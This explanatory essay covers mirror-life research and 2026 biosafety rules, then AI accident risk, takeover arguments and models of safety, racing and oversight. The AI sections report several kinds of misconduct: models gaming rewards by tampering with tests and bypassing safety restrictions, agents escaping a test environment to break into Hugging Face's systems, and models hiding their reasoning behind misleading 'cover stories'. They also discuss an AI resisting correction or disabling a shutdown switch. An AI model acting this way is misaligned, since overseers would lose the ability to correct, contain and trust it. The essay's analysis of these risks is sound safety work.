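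So far the warning has worked. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that no research group is known to be trying to make mirror organisms, and that experts think making one would take another 10 to 30 years. UNESCO has recommended a worldwide moratorium, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and other funders have refused to pay for research that leads to a mirror microbe. In February 2026 the WHO called for "clear red lines" around mirror organisms that can reproduce, as ECOticias' *Scientists warn about synthetic bacteria that could threaten life* (2026) puts it.

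Scientists rarely stop like this before the first trial. Geneticists paused some work on combining DNA from different organisms and met at Asilomar, California, in 1975, but they resumed it under safety rules. The physicists at Trinity checked their calculation and went ahead. Stopping work on mirror life was easier because the goal was still far away, no rival was close to reaching it, and chemists could make the useful molecules in other ways. A mirror microbe also would not have given anyone the kind of military advantage that an atomic bomb did.

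It is harder to decide where research toward mirror life should stop. Adamala would stop short of making mirror ribosomes, which would build a mirror cell's proteins. Zhu wants to develop them because they might make drugs more efficiently. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned that laboratories had already built several of the basic parts and that further progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create. If research on the parts continues, a later generation will have to keep the promise not to create mirror life when breaking it takes much less effort.

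### The rules in 2026

On 20 July 2026 the American government barred federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more harmful or easier to spread, defeating a vaccine, or recreating an extinct pathogen. Creating mirror organisms counts as making a biological agent more harmful. The ban covers any experiment that is meant to produce one of these outcomes, does produce one, or has a substantial risk of producing one, if the result could seriously harm society.

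Unlike the earlier American rules, the policy does not rely on a list of pathogens, so it could cover an unexpected finding like the mousepox result. Researchers who find that their work may meet the definition must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. A single independent board will review borderline proposals, and institutions that break the rules can lose federal biology funding for up to five years.

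The rules do not ban privately funded work. Institutions that take federal money must report such research, while others are only "strongly encouraged" to supervise it. A complete ban would need new legislation, according to the policy. Agencies had until mid-November to issue detailed guidance, and institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up review committees.

Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy's wording is so uncertain that it could prove too lax or too strict. Gronvall thinks the policy is meant to frighten researchers away from infectious diseases altogether. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), which reports both criticisms, adds that the government has suspended 40 projects since 2025. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the ban would make it harder to respond to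 outbreaks, and one of its officers told CIDRAP, in *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research*, that the country should pay for safer facilities and training instead. The critics' point also affects the risk calculation, because research that produces a vaccine or an early warning lowers the chance that an escape will spread.

No treaty sets binding safety standards for the world's laboratories. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans biological weapons but has no inspectors. The Soviet Union had already joined it when the accident at Sverdlovsk happened. The WHO inspects the two official smallpox stores, but its 2022 guidance on dangerous research is voluntary.

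The new American policy bars federal funding for biological research in "countries of concern", which according to Huxiu include China. This might keep Americans from paying for an unsafe laboratory abroad, but it also gives them less influence over how that laboratory works. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* recommends working with China in particular. It argues that secrecy cannot work when the materials and skills are available around the world, and that an agreement among allies alone could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent.

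## Accidents with advanced AI

An advanced AI system, unlike a stuck valve, might resist an engineer's attempt to correct it, because it can act on its own and may have learned goals that the correction would interfere with.

The accident in that case is the developers' mistake in creating such a system, and it can begin in training. Programmers write ordinary software as explicit instructions, but developers train an AI model partly by having it attempt many tasks, scoring the results, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This method, called reinforcement learning, works only as well as the scoring. If developers reward a model for code that passes a set of tests, it may learn to write good code or to tamper with the tests, since both earn the same score. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that more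 capable models are better at gaming their rewards, sometimes by bypassing safety restrictions.

AI accidents can already do harm outside the laboratory. In July 2026, AI agents still under evaluation used a chain of software flaws to escape the test environment that should have contained them, and broke into the working systems of another company, Hugging Face. The incident was very far from an existential catastrophe. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's own report on it.

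People can correct a dangerous system only if they notice the problem and can still stop the system. To spot problems, developers have relied partly on reading the step-by-step reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading "cover story" instead.

### The one-chance argument

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligent AI safe. Developers can test their safety methods on weaker systems and correct what goes wrong, but at some point they will use those methods on a system strong enough to stop them from correcting a failure. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 10* describe the task as reliably getting useful work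 from a superintelligence without causing a catastrophe.

People often call this moment the "first critical try". *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* ties it to the first time AI systems have a "decisive strategic advantage", roughly meaning they could kill or disempower all humans if they tried. The first critical try is a transition risk, like the first nuclear test.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* compares the problem to launching a space probe. Engineers cannot go and repair a probe after launch. They can include an antenna so that they can send it new software, but this doesn't help if the antenna itself is faulty. Similarly, a shutdown switch doesn't help if the AI has learned how to disable it.

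Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that an advanced AI is safe. If a system behaves well in 10,000 tests, the 3/n rule suggests that it misbehaves in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar situations. But a system that behaves well only while it is too weak to take over would also pass all 10,000 tests.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has objected that Yudkowsky often confuses the claim that developers must succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can learn nothing useful from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano rejects the second claim and expects researchers to learn a great deal by trial and error before that critical try. The first claim is true almost by definition, so the dispute is mainly about how well lessons from weaker systems apply to more powerful ones.

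They should carry over better if AI improves in small steps, because each system will be much like the last. But small steps are not enough by themselves. If one large jump has a 90% chance of going well and ten small steps have a 99% chance each, the chance that all ten go well is also about 90%. Small steps help if developers can find and fix problems between them, so that later steps are safer than they would otherwise be.

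Defenders of the book reply that a weak AI that tried to take over and failed would teach people something but not give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. *Will there be warning shots?*, another of the book's online notes, adds that the world is not ready to make full use of such warnings. It compares today's developers to alchemists who watch their colleagues go mad without realizing that mercury is the cause.

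A review in Lawfare finds the book's central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The one-chance argument mostly explains why a failure could be permanent, and is much less useful for estimating how likely that failure is.

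### Will there be time to adapt?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace of that transformation. For example, AI may speed up the discovery of new drugs while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even a technology as important as electricity can be "normal" in this sense.

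If Kapoor and colleagues are right, people will often have time to discover faults before letting AI run something essential. They also want many kinds of defence besides training AI to have good goals, and call resilience the most neglected of them. Stronger defences could delay the critical moment, because an AI would need more power to overcome them.

However, slow adoption does not restrain an AI that escapes from its developer. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face did not need anyone there to adopt them.

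AI may also be improving faster than before. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in the second half of 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

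The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Outsiders also cannot fully check it. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks.

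METR's finding is compatible with Kapoor and colleagues' view. Much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, and they agree that AI has improved rapidly on those. But they see a growing gap between those tasks and open-ended work. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

But a task can have a clear answer and still be important or dangerous. Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. Breaking into a computer also has a clear test of success, so AI could become dangerously good at it long before it can run a research programme.

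### Could safety work make the final accident worse?

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet up and asks for chalk, which will help her climb higher but will not stop her from falling. Giving it to her would be a mistake, because she would fall from a greater height. The three philosophers call their version for AI a "climb to Armageddon". It has four premises:

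1. A serious AI safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safety measures make AI more powerful, on average, by the time of the first failure.
4. People should not do something if they expect it to make things worse.

The argument's conclusion is that people should not work on AI safety. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable which premise is wrong. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.

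Suppose an AI accident this year would kill 10,000 people, and the toll rises by 8% a year as AI grows more powerful. If the chance of an accident is 20% a year, the first one kills about 15,000 people on average. If safety work halves that chance to 10%, the first accident tends to come later and kills more than 35,000 people on average.

But later accidents matter too, because a company can go on building stronger AI after an accident, whereas the climber's fall ends her climb. If AI grows more powerful at the same rate whether or not accidents happen, halving the yearly chance of an accident halves the expected number of deaths in every year, even though the first accident is worse. Withholding safety measures can help only if an early accident stops or slows the development of AI, or makes people much better at preventing the next one.

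Cappelen and colleagues discuss a similar objection. In their example, a terrorist plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving the village means that the first successful attack is a larger one, but saving it is still obviously right. They answer that AI differs because nobody can be sure the later disasters will happen anyway, and a small early disaster might make people more careful. The argument then depends on whether accidents lead to better decisions.

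The first premise is also doubtful, because failure is not certain if safety improves fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that it will:

- Every safeguard depends at some point on fallible people or equipment, which limits how reliable it can be.
- Near-perfect safety requires precise control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage.
- Even if AI also strengthens the safeguards, there will be times when the danger is briefly ahead.

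These are good reasons to expect some failures, but they do not show that the chance of failure can never drop fast enough. The philosophers also accept that the argument stops working once any failure would cause extinction, unless there is something worse than extinction. Beyond that point, safety measures would help humanity survive longer.

Cappelen and colleagues do not object to every safety measure. Sterilizing surgical instruments does not make them more dangerous, and handles fixed to the rock could help the climber and also slow her fall. In AI, the measures most like chalk would be those that make a product safe enough to sell without making its successor safer. They warn that AI that seems safe may attract more money, which would fund more dangerous systems sooner.

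### Four ways to survive powerful AI

In the *Philosophy of AI* article *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive the next few thousand years. They count both near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive. The four main ways they identify to avoid these outcomes differ greatly in what people would have to keep doing.

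| Way to survive | What makes humanity safe | What has to last |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity | The barriers, without any effort by people |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research that would make AI so powerful | A ban that covers the whole world |
| Alignment | Powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity | Suitable goals in every new generation of AI |
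| Oversight | People can detect and disable any AI that aims to destroy humanity | Successful detection and shutdown every time |

People could stop worrying about accidents only if AI reached a technical plateau. A ban would have to survive changes of government and the temptation to profit from breaking it. Cappelen and colleagues point out that no earlier ban prompted by accidents has held back a technology for a thousand years.

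Even alignment might not remove the danger permanently, because each new AI design could bring it back. An AI with harmless goals would not need guarding, even if it did not care about people. One interested only in obscure mathematics, for example, might leave them alone. But companies would have little use for such an AI and would go on to build another.

Oversight is the most demanding. For it to have an even chance of working for 3,000 years, the yearly chance of a fatal failure can be no higher than about 1 in 4,300.

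Cappelen and colleagues use the four ways to estimate the chance of destruction. Humanity dies out or loses its freedom only if all four fail, so they multiply the chances of failure, each given that the previous ones have failed. The chance of destruction is about 6% if each way has a 50% chance of working, 1 in 10,000 if each has a 90% chance, and about 66% if each has a 10% chance. The result therefore depends far more on the inputs, which are guesses, than on the method.

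In one of their scenarios, a safety measure prevents an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because nothing terrible happens, nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI destroys humanity. They suggest that safety researchers, as well as trying to prevent accidents and near misses, should prepare to use them to win support for a ban.

To lead to a ban, an accident would have to be large enough to frighten people, clearly the fault of an AI, and hard to blame on something developers could easily fix. Small accidents are more likely but less persuasive. The Hugging Face incident has not led to a ban so far. Cappelen and colleagues do not conclude that people should let accidents happen, since accidents would certainly cause harm but might not lead to a ban.

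### What slower progress would change

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* looks at a much shorter period. It begins when AI can automate programming and ends when AI outperforms the best human experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The hazard rate in each month is

hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the strongest AI, which rises from 0 to 1 at the rate dF/dt. The first term, h(F), is state risk, which accrues every month because an AI in use has repeated opportunities to do harm. The second term is transition risk, which comes from training stronger models, and k(F) is the transition risk per unit of capability gained. S is safety knowledge, which reduces both risks.

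A catastrophe here means a permanent loss of human control over AI. The assumed 75% chance of one comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. That chance corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 1.39, split evenly between state risk and transition risk.

Suppose every step takes twice as long and people learn nothing extra about safety in the added time. In this model, state risk doubles from 0.69 to 1.39, while transition risk stays at 0.69. The total is then about 2.08, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 87.5%.

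The result changes if people use the time for safety research. At the model's usual rate, about eight months of research halves all later risk, so a 12-month pause at the beginning would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. But the rate was chosen to produce that 40%, which again came from the AI Futures Project's example. The result is therefore not evidence that a real pause would work so well.

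A company could also take computing power away from its customers and use it for more safety research, without delaying its stronger models. In the main example, customers receive 11.5% less service over the 18 months than they otherwise would, and the company does much of the extra research early, so that the research protects against more of the later danger. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a less pessimistic version.

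The model assumes a very short time of perils, which ends once AI outperforms the best experts, perhaps because people can then use it to keep its successors safe. If the danger continued afterwards, surviving the 18 months would not be enough.

### What competition would change

When several companies are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), each has to consider what its rivals will do. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model such a race. In their model, each company divides limited resources between speed and safety. A company that puts more into safety makes its AGI less likely to cause doom, but it takes longer to build AGI and is less likely to be first.

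If more companies share a fixed amount of resources, together they spend more of it on speed, and AGI is more likely to be disastrous when it comes. If there are enough companies, they keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good.

Racing to build AGI can be rational for each company. Suppose, with made-up figures, that AGI has a 30% chance of causing doom whoever builds it, that a company loses 100 points if doom happens, and that it gains 20 if it builds AGI first without disaster. A company that wins the race loses 16 points on average, since 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 100 = −16. If a rival wins, the company loses 30 on average. Each company would prefer that nobody built AGI, but if somebody is going to, it would rather be the winner. The physicists in Bostrom's story of a bomb that might ignite the atmosphere faced the same choice.

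In the model, more money always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk depends on how many companies are racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor can sometimes help. Mergers have a drawback that the model leaves out, which is that they would give fewer people control over a very powerful technology.

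### Warning signs inside AI companies

Nobody has measured the existential risk from AI. The models of computing power and competition start from assumed risks, METR measured how fast AI is progressing, and the evidence from inside AI companies is about how people there behave and what they fear.

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are vulnerable to the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs, as they did before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They compare these companies with the organizations behind *Challenger*, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, and look for four causes of this gradual acceptance.

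Pressure to release products quickly can force people who urge caution to prove that a system is dangerous. Companies can also become overconfident, treating each release without a disaster as evidence that the next will be safe. Safety researchers' concerns may never reach the people who decide on releases. Outside supervision is weak, because AI companies largely write and enforce their own safety policies, much as Boeing's employees did a large part of the work of certifying the 737 MAX.

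Barkett and colleagues admit that "consistency is not proof", since organizations that were learning could also see safety researchers resign and rewrite their safety policies, as AI companies have. They propose testing whether policy changes follow new safety findings, which would suggest that companies are learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest that standards are slipping. Nobody has yet done this. AI companies also discuss their own dangers far more openly than NASA or Boeing did.

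Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, which is more outside scrutiny than the comparison with Boeing suggests. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, so METR was less independent than a public accident investigator.

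In November 2026 Mills reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several said executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. Mills spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people, so her report cannot show how common these views are.

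Her report only partly fits the theory of drift. The employees had noticed the danger and were arguing about it, and the companies were holding back models they could have sold. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed work on a recent model to improve security. It will be harder for them to keep holding back when a competitor does not.

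The Hugging Face incident involved models that nobody had released, so keeping the strongest models inside the companies permanently, as some people in the debate want, would not have prevented it. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The policy would still keep those models away from careless or malicious customers.
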